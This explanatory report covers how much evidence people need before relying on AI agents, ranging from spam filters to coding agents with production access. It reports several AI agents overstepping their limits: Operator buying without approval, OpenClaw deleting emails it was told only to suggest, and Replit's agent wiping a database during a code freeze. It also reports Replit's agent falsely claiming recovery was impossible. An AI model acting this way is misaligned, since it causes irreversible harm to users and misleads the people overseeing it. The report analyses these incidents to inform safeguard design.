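# How much trust and transparency an AI agent needs, from spam filters to life-critical uses

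## What people need to know before they rely on an AI agent

An AI agent is software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person directing every step. A spam filter that moves messages out of an inbox is a simple example. Other agents buy groceries, change live computer systems or steer cars. People give work to agents because they cannot or do not want to do every step themselves, and for the same reason they do not watch every step. Before they rely on an agent, they need to know whether it does what they want and avoids what they do not want.

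An agent that can complete a task may still take steps the user didn't ask for. In 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tried Operator, an agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that uses websites on a person's behalf. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. In under ten minutes Operator had bought a dozen eggs and paid for delivery. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the transaction at $31.43. The eggs arrived, but Fowler had only asked Operator to find them, and it hadn't checked with him before buying.

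OpenAI had foreseen this kind of error. In the safety section of its launch announcement, which Futurism quoted, it wrote that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. After the purchase, OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". A careful shopper who had read the announcement would therefore have answered the second question incorrectly.

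### Trust, assurance and Winikoff's prerequisites

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent when they would lose something if it failed. Singh and Mayer, who apply a 1995 framework for trust to AI, add the condition that the person cannot monitor or control the party they depend on. Under that condition, a shopper who checks every click before the agent makes it is relying on her own checks and does not yet trust the agent.

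Trustworthiness is different, at least in engineering. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), a paper from a British research programme on autonomous systems, applies the word to systems whose design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and mitigate harmful ones, which roughly combines the two questions. Singh and Mayer use the same word for the trusting person's own judgement, which may be mistaken. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is in the task at hand. For example, an agent may deserve a good deal of trust in comparing prices and very little in spending money.

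People can trust an AI agent too much or too little. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use three terms from earlier research on automation: misuse is relying on an agent too much, disuse is leaving a capable agent idle or switching it off too soon, and abuse is using an agent where it does not belong. They also warn against measuring trust by asking people about it. In one experiment they cite, feedback on a system's performance raised the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not reflect it. Behaviour is the better measure, including which tasks people hand over, whether they accept a plan, and when they take back control.

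Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in an agent's behaviour under stated conditions. Israelsen and Ahmed call this "hard" assurance. They use "soft" assurance for anything about an agent that raises or lowers a user's trust, such as an on-screen message saying the agent will check before buying. Such a message can raise trust a lot with no evidence behind it, which is roughly what happened with the eggs.

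Engineers use verification to check that a system meets its specification, and validation to check that the specification is the right one. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, phrase the two questions as "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?". Operator failed verification because OpenAI wanted it to ask before buying and it did not. If a company had instead specified an agent that gets eggs to the door as fast as possible, an agent that bought them without asking would meet the specification. It would still fail validation, because the specification left out the requirement to ask first, which customers take for granted.

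The computer scientist Michael Winikoff has proposed three prerequisites for trusting an autonomous system appropriately, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) restates them:

- recourse, a social framework through which a person whom the system has harmed can have the outcome reviewed, corrected or compensated;
- explanation, the system's ability to account for a decision that turned out badly for the user;
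- verification and validation, to give assurance that the key properties of its behaviour hold.

Recourse is on the list because no system is perfect, and a dependable route to compensation makes it reasonable to rely on an agent that sometimes fails. In an article for The Conversation, Winikoff suggests that this route could be legal or a form of insurance, perhaps modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation. He has doubts about the courts, where an individual may face a large multinational. He does not dwell on the fact that recourse becomes a weaker reason to rely on an agent as the potential harm grows, since money can fully make up for a lost $31 but cannot undo a death.

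Explanation matters most when an agent's behaviour is correct but looks odd. Winikoff gives the example of software that assigns rescuers to places after a disaster. An order may be right for the operation as a whole but make no sense to the rescuer who receives it, and she is unlikely to follow it without an explanation. Explanations also help people seek recourse, because a claim for compensation needs evidence of what went wrong.

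He thinks of verification as mathematical proof, for instance that a car will never accelerate when it has detected another car directly ahead. Such a proof covers the car's decision but not whether its sensors will detect the other car, which engineers have to test separately.

Winikoff argues that all three conditions are necessary but does not claim they are sufficient. He calls them "educated guesses" because the experiments that would show what makes people trust such systems had not yet been done when he wrote. He also set aside systems that learn and change over time, which is a large exception now that so many agents run on machine learning. The list is best read as a set of things to ask for, and how much of each is needed remains an open question.

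### Risk, and what it leaves out

How much people need to know before they rely on an AI agent depends first on risk, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $500 is an expected loss of $5, and so is a 1 in 2 chance of losing $10. But a sensible person may want quite different evidence about two agents with the same expected loss.

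How much evidence people need before they rely on an agent depends partly on how fully and easily they can undo its actions. If an agent archives the wrong email, the owner can retrieve it, so she can start with little evidence and learn the agent's weaknesses from its early mistakes. If the agent deletes email permanently, she can't undo those mistakes, so she needs the evidence before she first uses it.

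The number of people affected also matters, partly because more people means more harm. Another reason is that a fault in an agent is in every copy of it, unlike a careless clerk's mistakes, which are limited to the files on one desk. One bad update can therefore reach all the agent's customers on the same day, along with people who never chose to use it.

Human oversight of an AI agent is useful only if the person can intervene quickly enough to limit the harm. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), was using an agent called OpenClaw to help with her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 messages. Yue saw it happening but could not stop it from her phone,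 so she ran to the computer it was running on, and by the time she could act the damage was large.

People also need to know how likely they are to notice an agent's errors. Someone whose agent orders unwanted eggs will find out when the eggs arrive with a bill, but may not notice when an agent files an important message in the wrong folder. Unnoticed errors do harm for longer, and they make the agent's record look better than it is because people count them as successes.

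Safety engineers have long set stricter requirements for greater risks. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level applies to a safety function, a part of the system that prevents a particular harm, such as a control that shuts a valve when pressure climbs too high. Engineers estimate the risk without that function and compare it with the risk they will tolerate. Each tenfold increase in the ratio between the two raises the required level by roughly one.

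| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, for functions in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

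Only dangerous failures count toward the allowance, so a control that shuts the valve unnecessarily is a nuisance but doesn't use any of it up. SIL 4 is the highest level. If it would still leave too much risk, the engineers must add another kind of protection, such as a mechanical relief valve that opens under pressure regardless of what the electronics do. Aviation has its own failure-rate targets, and Canadian and European rules sort automated systems into legal tiers, but they all require more of a system when more is at stake.

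### How rare a failure must be, and how many trials would show it

The principle can be put into a formula. If people can say how much harm they would accept in a year, the failure rate they can tolerate follows:

tolerable failure rate = tolerable harm per year ÷ (uses per year × harm per failure)

Suppose, as an example of a trivial use, that an agent writes 500 shopping lists a year for a household. Each bad list wastes about $2 of food, and the household would accept $100 of waste a year. The tolerable failure rate is then 100 ÷ (500 × 2), or 1 in 10, so the agent could get 50 lists a year wrong and still be worth having.

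For a high-stakes example, again with invented numbers, suppose an agent adjusts the valves in a chemical plant 10,000 times a year. A dangerous error costs $10 million, and the owner accepts an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The tolerable rate of dangerous errors is then 100,000 ÷ (10,000 × 10,000,000), or 1 in a million adjustments. At that rate, there would be one such error every hundred years on average.

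The hard part of this calculation is choosing the inputs. Someone has to express all the harm in a single unit, and the people who decide how much is tolerable may not be the people who would suffer it. The formula also treats one disaster a century as equal to steady small losses with the same total, which few people do. It does show, though, that the tolerable rate depends on how many copies of the agent are in use, which is easy to miss. If the owner installs the same agent in ten plants and wants to keep the total yearly harm the same, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 10 million.

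A target failure rate is useful only if someone can check it. Suppose testers run an agent n times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. The borderline value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

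| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a single failure | Time this takes at 10,000 trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | under 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 300 years |

The household can settle its question with about thirty lists, which takes about three weeks of ordinary use, while the plant owner would need three centuries. Simulation can shorten that, but the result is only as good as the simulator. These figures also assume no failures. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

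The rule also assumes that trials are independent of one another and resemble future use, which is often untrue for agents. A thousand runs of nearly the same request are closer to one trial than to a thousand. After the underlying model is updated, earlier test results describe a different system. Fraudsters and others who want the agent to fail do not pick their requests at random. The rule further depends on testers noticing errors, because a tester who overlooks them will record no failures however badly the agent performs.

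Yue's experience shows that an agent's performance under one set of conditions may not predict its performance under another. According to TechBriefly, her agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she connected it to her larger, real one. It was reasonable to collect that evidence, but it bounded the failure rate only in the test inbox. No number of additional weeks without failures there would have bounded the rate in the real inbox. She needed a reason to think that the two inboxes were alike in whatever made the agent wait for permission.

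So testing alone is not enough for high-stakes uses. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* lists other sources of confidence, including formal verification at design time and monitoring while the system runs. Winikoff held that autonomous systems behave in ways too complex for testing to cover, so developers need mathematical proof, though he conceded that the techniques could handle only small systems at the time. Winfield and colleagues describe verifying systems that learn as still a research problem. That leaves much to learn from failures as they happen, provided someone can find out what caused them.

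### IEEE 7001: transparency for five audiences

The purpose of transparency is to let people find out why an AI agent behaves as it does, but people use the word loosely. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven standards, guidelines and laws. Nearly all required transparency, but they differed on what information had to be given and to whom, and were often vague. The IEEE, a professional body of engineers that also writes technical standards, has tried to do better with IEEE 7001, a standard devoted to transparency. Winfield and colleagues, who worked on it, described the draft under the name P7001.

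They define transparency as a transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and come at a level of detail and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient. By this definition, giving a shopper a million lines of raw log is not transparency, and neither is giving anyone a reassuring but false message. Explanation is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

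Because the right form depends on the recipient, the standard distinguishes five audiences:

- users, who need to understand what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict it;
- the general public and bystanders, who should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects about them;
- safety certifiers, who need evidence of how the maker verified and validated the system;
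- accident investigators, who need to trace what led to a failure;
- lawyers and expert witnesses, who draw on all of this and also on records of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each audience has a scale from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most that anyone could achieve. Each level describes a property that an assessor can judge present or absent. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system already had or could easily add, and deliberately set some higher levels beyond what engineers could do at the time. For users of robots, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive guide or simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?", and level 5 is undefined.

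The scale for investigators shows most clearly what each step adds. Each level includes the ones below it:

1. The robot carries a device that records the situation around it before and during an accident, for later playback.
2. It keeps a log, with dates and times, of what its sensors registered, what users commanded and what its moving parts did.
3. The log follows an open or industry standard, and it also contains the robot's high-level decisions.
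4. The log also contains the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers give investigators tools to visualise the log.

These definitions are for robots, but they apply fairly easily to software. For the egg purchase, a level 2 log would record Fowler's request, the web pages Operator loaded and the clicks it made, each with a time. Level 3 would add the decision to place the order, and level 4 the reason for placing it without asking. OpenAI said it was examining why confirmations sometimes failed to appear, which suggests that it could not simply look up the reason, whatever else it had logged.

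Winfield and colleagues say an ethical risk assessment should determine how much of this a given product needs, and they work through two fictional examples. The first, RoboTED, is a teddy bear with a chatbot, an internet connection and cameras for eyes. It can trip people up or overheat, a child may come to believe that it cares for them, and parents may trust it too much. The second is a robot vacuum cleaner that nextVac, a maker of household models, wants to sell to hospitals and care homes.

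| Audience | Toy bear: levels it reaches | Hospital vacuum cleaner: levels it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

The comparison is inexact because the toy's column describes a finished product and the vacuum cleaner's describes a plan. Users get a manual and an online guide in both cases, even though the vacuum cleaner would work in a hospital. Because more is at stake there, the plan provides more information, mostly to experts who can check the maker's claims. Certifiers would get a simulation of the robot, investigators a record of decisions, and lawyers complete audit trails.

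The plan for the vacuum cleaner also explains why it does not go to a higher level of transparency. The vacuum cleaner has only a few behaviours and does not learn, so investigators do not need the reasons for its decisions. By the same argument, an agent that can do almost anything a person can do with a web browser would need level 4, which requires the reasons for its decisions. These are hard to supply. A program can easily record that it placed an order, but the reason it records may not be the real cause.

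Winfield and colleagues could not settle whether a bare log is enough or whether the information needs interpreting. An interpretation generated by the system may introduce errors, while an inspector can look at every part of a neural network (software that learns its behaviour from examples) and still not understand what it does. They also note that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, as when an explanation from the toy reveals something about the child. It can also make people overconfident, and they cite a study in which explanations led people to trust a model too much. Experiments with medical AI have since examined that effect more closely. If explanations raise trust whether or not the agent deserves it, a "why did you just do that?" button is another soft assurance and may make people's trust less well calibrated.

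It is also easy to comply with the standard. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a user manual would be enough. Winfield and colleagues themselves call it misleading to say only that a product "is compliant", and want makers to publish the level it reaches for each audience.

The IEEE (2022) published the final version in March 2022. It covers systems that use machine learning and the data used to train them, and the IEEE intends it as an "umbrella" from which standards for particular fields could develop. In *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) reviewed the draft for the European Commission's research centre to assess whether it could support the EU's AI law. They found it valuable on human oversight and record-keeping, especially its guidance on logging decisions and internal events for investigators.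 They had reservations about the top levels, some of which require explanations that may be difficult to achieve in practice or methods still being researched, and they recommended basic measures that are mature and robust.

Researchers have also used the standard. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, a data set on how people react to humanlike robots, includes an experimental condition based on the standard's requirements for non-expert users and bystanders. In that condition, the robot gave more and better information and gestured as it spoke, and the room had signs. This is evidence that people can turn the requirements into a design, but not that a company has changed a product to meet them or that users were safer as a result.

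### The safety case

To decide whether to rely on an agent, people need an explanation of why the evidence is enough for the intended use, as well as the evidence itself, such as logs, proofs or test records. In safety engineering, this explanation is given in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes a main claim and defines the operating boundary, meaning the conditions, permitted actions and controls within which the claim holds. It then breaks the main claim into narrower claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. A good safety case also states its assumptions and what would invalidate it.

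In an invented example, a company's top claim is that its shopping agent will spend a customer's money without approval in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. The claim applies only when the agent is used in the company's own app, at three named shops, with a limit of $100 an order. Three narrower claims support the top claim.

The agent cannot pay by itself. A separate program holds the payment details and releases them only after the customer presses a button. An inspection of the code supports this, as does a report from an independent assessor (a qualified party other than the developer or the operator) who tried to bypass the button and failed.

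The customer approves what the agent is actually about to buy. The company compared 30,000 orders with the screens its customers had seen and found no mismatches. By the 3/n rule, this result supports a mismatch rate below 1 in 10,000 if future orders resemble past ones.

An error that gets through stays small. The evidence for this is the limit set at the bank and a trial in which staff cancelled orders within an hour and got the money back.

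The argument depends mostly on the separate program, which works whatever the agent does, like a relief valve on a boiler. That makes it a better safeguard than an instruction to ask first, which both Operator and OpenClaw had. The argument can also be challenged, as it should be. It assumes that customers read the screen before they press the button, but people who have approved two hundred orders may well have stopped reading. The company could check for this by watching for approvals that come within a second.

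A more serious objection is that many shops let customers save a card in their account. An agent working inside such an account could place an order without using the payment program, and the first of the three claims would be false. Neither the code inspection nor the 30,000 orders would reveal this if nobody in the sample had a saved card, and more testing of the same kind would not help. The company would have to block the shops' own checkout pages or narrow the boundary to accounts with no card on file.

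## Spam filters

Most email users rely on a spam filter to choose which messages reach their inbox. European law puts these filters in its lowest risk tier, and few users have asked for evidence that theirs works. That is reasonable for most mail, but less so when the mail is urgent or political, even if the filter is the same.

### From a message to a decision

Early filters used handwritten rules that people had to revise whenever spammers changed their wording. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter that learns from mail people have already sorted. It measures how often each of a few hundred chosen words appears in spam and in good mail. It then checks which of those words a new message contains and uses the frequencies to calculate the probability that the message is spam.

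As an invented example, suppose one message in six is spam, so the odds of spam are 1 to 5 before the filter looks at the text. "Prize" is 40 times as common in spam as in good mail, and "free" is 10 times as common. Ignoring absent words, a message with both has odds of 1/5 × 40 × 10, or 80 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.8%. Multiplying this way relies on the "naive" assumption that words appear independently. In fact "free" and "prize" tend to appear together, so the filter counts much of the same evidence twice and overestimates the probability of spam.

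Whether 98.8% is enough to block the message depends on what a mistake costs. Let the cost of letting one spam message through be 1, and the cost of losing a good message be L. If the probability of spam is p, delivering the message costs p on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × L. Blocking is cheaper when

p > (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to p > L / (1 + L).

The value of L depends largely on what the filter does with a message it blocks. If it deletes the message, Androutsopoulos and colleagues consider an L of 999 reasonable, since most users would find losing good mail unacceptable. They also describe a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, with a simple riddle to keep out machines. A mistake then means only a little extra work for the sender, and L falls to 9, or to 1 if the recipient doesn't mind giving the sender that work. *Learning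 to Filter Spam E-Mail* adds a filter that only flags suspect messages and leaves them in the mailbox, for which L can also be low. The message in the example, at 98.8%, would be blocked at the first two thresholds below and delivered at the third.

| What happens to a blocked message | L | Block above | Spam caught | Blocked messages that were spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, or returned at no cost to the recipient | 1 | 50% | 82.8% | 99.5% |
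| Returned, counting the sender's work | 9 | 90% | 78.4% | 99.5% |
| Deleted | 999 | 99.9% | 63.7% | 100% |

The last two columns show the best results Androutsopoulos and colleagues got from 2,412 good messages, taken from a linguists' mailing list, and 481 spam messages. They did not trust the bottom row, though it looks excellent, because the filter was worth having at L = 999 only when it used exactly 300 words and all the available training mail. A simpler version caught more spam, 73.8%, but lost about two good messages. With each of those counted 999 times, the result was roughly four times worse than having no filter.

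That version was also overconfident. Of the messages it rated more than 99.9% likely to be spam, about 1 in 175 was good mail, when fewer than 1 in 1,000 should have been. A strict threshold gives little protection if the filter's probabilities are overconfident.

Even a perfect score on 2,412 good messages could not have shown that the version in the bottom row was worth using at L = 999. To be worth using, it must lose fewer than about 1 good message in 7,900. By the 3/n rule, showing that would take nearly 24,000 good messages without a mistake, about ten times what the researchers had. They concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted mail, but clearly useful if people could recover what it blocked. Making blocked messages recoverable did more for safety than any adjustment they made to the classifier.

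### What Google tells users and senders

Gmail puts suspected spam in a folder that users can check. They can correct the filter by marking a message as spam or moving it back to the inbox. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022), by an email specialist, distinguishes Gmail's user-specific filters from its global ones. Google uses spam reports as one of its signals, so one user's report may also affect other people's mail.

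Warnings sometimes include a reason. According to *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall, some people who opened a Republican fundraising link were warned that the site "could be used to steal your personal information" and had previously hosted phishing pages (fake pages that collect passwords). Users can act on that explanation but have no way to check it.

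Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to prove that the mail comes from them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Since November 2025, Google may delay or refuse mail that breaks these rules. Its *Postmaster Tools dashboards* show senders whether they meet each requirement and how often users report their mail as spam.

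That rate can mislead because it covers only messages that reached the inboxes of engaged users, according to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells email tools. If Gmail has already sent most of a campaign's mail to spam, few people are left to complain, and the sender's rate looks good.

Users would not learn much from a provider's overall accuracy either. In the linguists' mail, 83.4% of the messages were good, so a filter that let every message through would have been that accurate. Users need to know what share of good mail the filter hides, separately from what share of spam it catches.

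Google does not publish the full workings of its spam filter, and this secrecy makes the filter harder to evade. A spammer who knew that "prize" multiplied the odds of a message being spam by 40 would write "award" instead. Spammers can still test messages on their own accounts until one gets through, but that takes time, and the filter may change before they finish. The secrecy also hurts honest senders, who can't find out exactly why their mail was filtered out.

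### When the spam folder is not enough

A spam folder makes errors reversible only if people check it soon enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deleting a spam message costs someone 5 cents of her time. An invitation to a job interview is worth $500 to her, and she has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it in the spam folder too late. Hiding the invitation then costs $50 on average, so L is 1,000. For this message, the folder is about as dangerous as deletion was in the early research. For a shop's newsletter, which is just as useful next week, L might be 1. The filter can't reliably identify which messages are this valuable.

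Campaign email is also time-sensitive, because an appeal for votes or money is useless after the election. When a filter wrongly marks it as spam, much of the loss falls on the sender, and the recipient may not care. Because one provider filters mail for millions of voters, an error that barely affects each voter can do a campaign serious harm.

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) at North Carolina State University measured how filters treated campaign mail before the 2020 US election. They opened 102 new accounts, split equally between Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed the accounts up to the mailing lists of 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 emails between July and November.

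In accounts left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican email and 8.2% of Democratic email to spam. The other services sent a larger share of Democratic email to spam, Outlook by 95.8% to 75.4% and Yahoo by 14.2 percentage points.

The campaigns might have written different kinds of email, so the researchers compared messages that were alike in length, links, capital letters and other such features, and then messages on similar topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison, which the researchers took as a sign that the sender's party played a role.

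But the comparison did not include how often other people had reported each sender's earlier mail as spam. If recipients complained more about Republican campaigns, a filter that ignored party could produce the same gap. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the filters may have learned from voters' complaints, and say they have no reason to think the companies intended the bias.

They also tested whether users could correct the filters, using four accounts on each service for each kind of correction. Reading every message made almost no difference. Moving messages between folders every five days, five times in all, changed Gmail's behaviour a great deal.

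| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic email sent to spam | Republican email sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Left the accounts untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved everything in the inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved everything in spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Outlook hardly responded when the account holder repeatedly moved mail out of the spam folder in the same way. Its spam rates fell by only 5 points for Democrats and 8.3 for Republicans, so it still hid most of the mail that the account holder had shown they wanted. Gmail's result is encouraging for anyone who checks the spam folder, but Iqbal and colleagues note that people rarely do.

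### The dispute over Gmail

Google denies political bias. In a 2025 statement quoted by Townhall, it said that its filters use signals such as users' spam reports and "apply equally to all senders". This is compatible with the North Carolina figures, since the same rules can produce different results for different senders. But a campaign cannot tell from the statement how much of the gap came from spam reports, or whether those reports were about its own mail.

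The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, citing the study and alleging that Gmail had diverted RNC emails to spam for a short period each month. The RNC also claimed that the diversions stopped once it sued, according to Goldman (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*. Goldman, a law professor critical of the suit, says the study's authors objected to the RNC's reading of their work.

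A federal judge dismissed the case, calling the RNC's claims of bad faith "pure speculation", and the Federal Election Commission dismissed a separate complaint. An appeals court upheld the judge's dismissal on January 16, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026), the court held that Google, unlike an airline or taxi service, is not a "common carrier" under California law. The rulings settled what Google legally owed the RNC but did not establish why the emails had gone to spam.

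In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to the head of Google's parent company. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), warned that filtering that kept people from receiving political messages they expected might be unfair or deceptive, and could lead to an investigation. The letter contains no test of the filter and relies on press reports and complaints, including a New York Post story that Gmail had marked links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious.

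Inbox.The GOP, a party-aligned project, later reviewed more than 12,000 emails over 90 days and reported that 64% of Democratic mail reached the inbox, compared with 46% of Republican mail. Townhall, which published the result in March 2026, treats it as proof of suppression, but, as in 2020, a gap in placement cannot show what caused it.

*Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), an opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports on the second study, in which researchers at the Universities of Iowa and Alabama estimated that Republicans lost $117 million in donations over two periods in 2025. Delivery returned to normal after Google stopped using an outside blocklist that September, so the blocklist is a possible cause. A blocklist that flags a donation platform's address can affect every campaign that links there, whatever the filter's makers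 think of the party. Google disputes the study's methods, and The Blaze accepts that the research does not establish political bias as the cause.

In August 2026 Google announced a program for verified political senders, to start on September 8. To join, campaigns must register with an election authority, pass an identity check and keep spam reports below 0.3% over 14 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) describes the program as an easier way to bypass the filter, and quotes a Democratic strategist who expects a flood of "unwanted political spam".

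CaptainDNS disputes the word "bypass". A 2022 pilot did exempt campaigns from ordinary spam detection, but Google doesn't promise that exemption in its new rules. It says only that a suspended sender returns to standard filtering, which implies that members get some other, unspecified treatment. Campaigns now know what they must do to join, but neither they nor the recipients of their mail know how much difference joining makes.

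### How much evidence a spam filter needs

For ordinary mail, a user can do without an explanation of how the filter works as long as its errors do little harm and she can see and easily correct them. She can check all of this herself. If she looks through 300 messages in her spam folder and finds none she wanted, then by the 3/n rule, probably fewer than 1 in 100 of the messages sent there are good, provided her future mail is similar. If she finds one, she can move it back and see whether the next message from that sender arrives. Outlook's results are a reason to try this, because a correction button is of little use if it doesn't change how the filter sorts mail.

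The easiest way to avoid missing urgent mail is often not to rely on the filter. An employer can phone as well as write, and a user expecting an important message can check the spam folder that day.

Campaigns have no such check, because they can't look in their supporters' spam folders. They need an independent assessor to run test accounts like those in North Carolina continuously, and they need the provider to report how much mail from each verified sender it puts in spam and how much of that users move back to the inbox. Google could publish those figures without revealing which words or signals the filter uses. The figures would let a campaign notice a faulty blocklist within days, in time to reach its supporters before the vote.

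## Coding agents with access to live systems

Coding agents write and change software. Unlike a spam filter, which can hide a message, a coding agent can run almost any command its user could type. It combines a language model, which generates text, with tools that act on some of that text by, for example, opening a file, running a program or altering a database. The harm an agent can do depends mostly on which systems those tools can access.

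### How permissions set the stakes

Programmers try out changes on a development system, which is separate from the production system that customers use. They may also run an agent in a sandbox, an environment with no access to anything outside it. An agent that can only read files in a sandbox can waste time and give bad advice, but the same model can erase a company's records with one wrong command if it has the credentials (passwords and keys) for a production database.

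In an invented example, an agent runs 10,000 commands a year and its owner will accept $500 of damage a year. In a sandbox that holds a copy of the database, a destructive mistake costs $5 of somebody's time. The tolerable failure rate is 500 ÷ (10,000 × 5), or 1 in 100, and by the 3/n rule about 300 commands without a failure would show that the agent meets it. In the production database, the same mistake costs $50,000. The tolerable rate falls to 1 in a million, which, as with the chemical plant, would take 300 years of use to show. A test record that justifies using the agent in the sandbox is therefore almost no evidence that the same agent is reliable enough for production.

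*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic mode for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, the agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because programmers can review and undo those edits. A program checks most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, and can block them.

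People often grant coding agents more access than they realise. Users of Claude Code can write rules that let it run certain commands without asking. A rule that allows Python, a programming language, allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules for running commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a whole language such as Python.

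### The Replit agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers make software by describing what they want in ordinary language. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's production database, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

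He evidently expected the agent to obey the freeze. In posts that The Stack quoted, he asked how anyone could use Replit for a live product "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit then used one database for previews, testing and production.

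Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". People treat development work as low-risk because they assume a mistake will damage only a copy of the data. Replit had no separate copy, so development work there was never low-risk.

The agent's account of the damage was also wrong. LatestLY, citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's own documentation, which The Stack quoted, already stated that rollbacks covered database changes.

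SaaStr describes the false claim as an attempt at concealment. TechTarget reported Masad's more mundane explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent either made the claim up or did not know the recovery options. The public evidence does not establish which explanation is correct, but ignorance would be enough to explain the claim, because a language model can answer confidently about backups even when it has no information about them.

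The same caution applies to the agent's apology. According to TechTarget, the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic error in judgment". According to Tom's Hardware, it also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The agent generated that explanation after the event, in reply to Lemkin's questions, and nobody has shown that anything resembling panic caused the deletion.

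According to heise online, Lemkin got his data back but lost about 100 hours of work, and was to receive compensation. An action is reversible in practice only if the person affected knows how to reverse it. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, and if he had believed it, he might have given up the data and started again from nothing.

According to Fortune, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most valuable of these changes because it protects production data even when an agent ignores an instruction.

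### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' summary, AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

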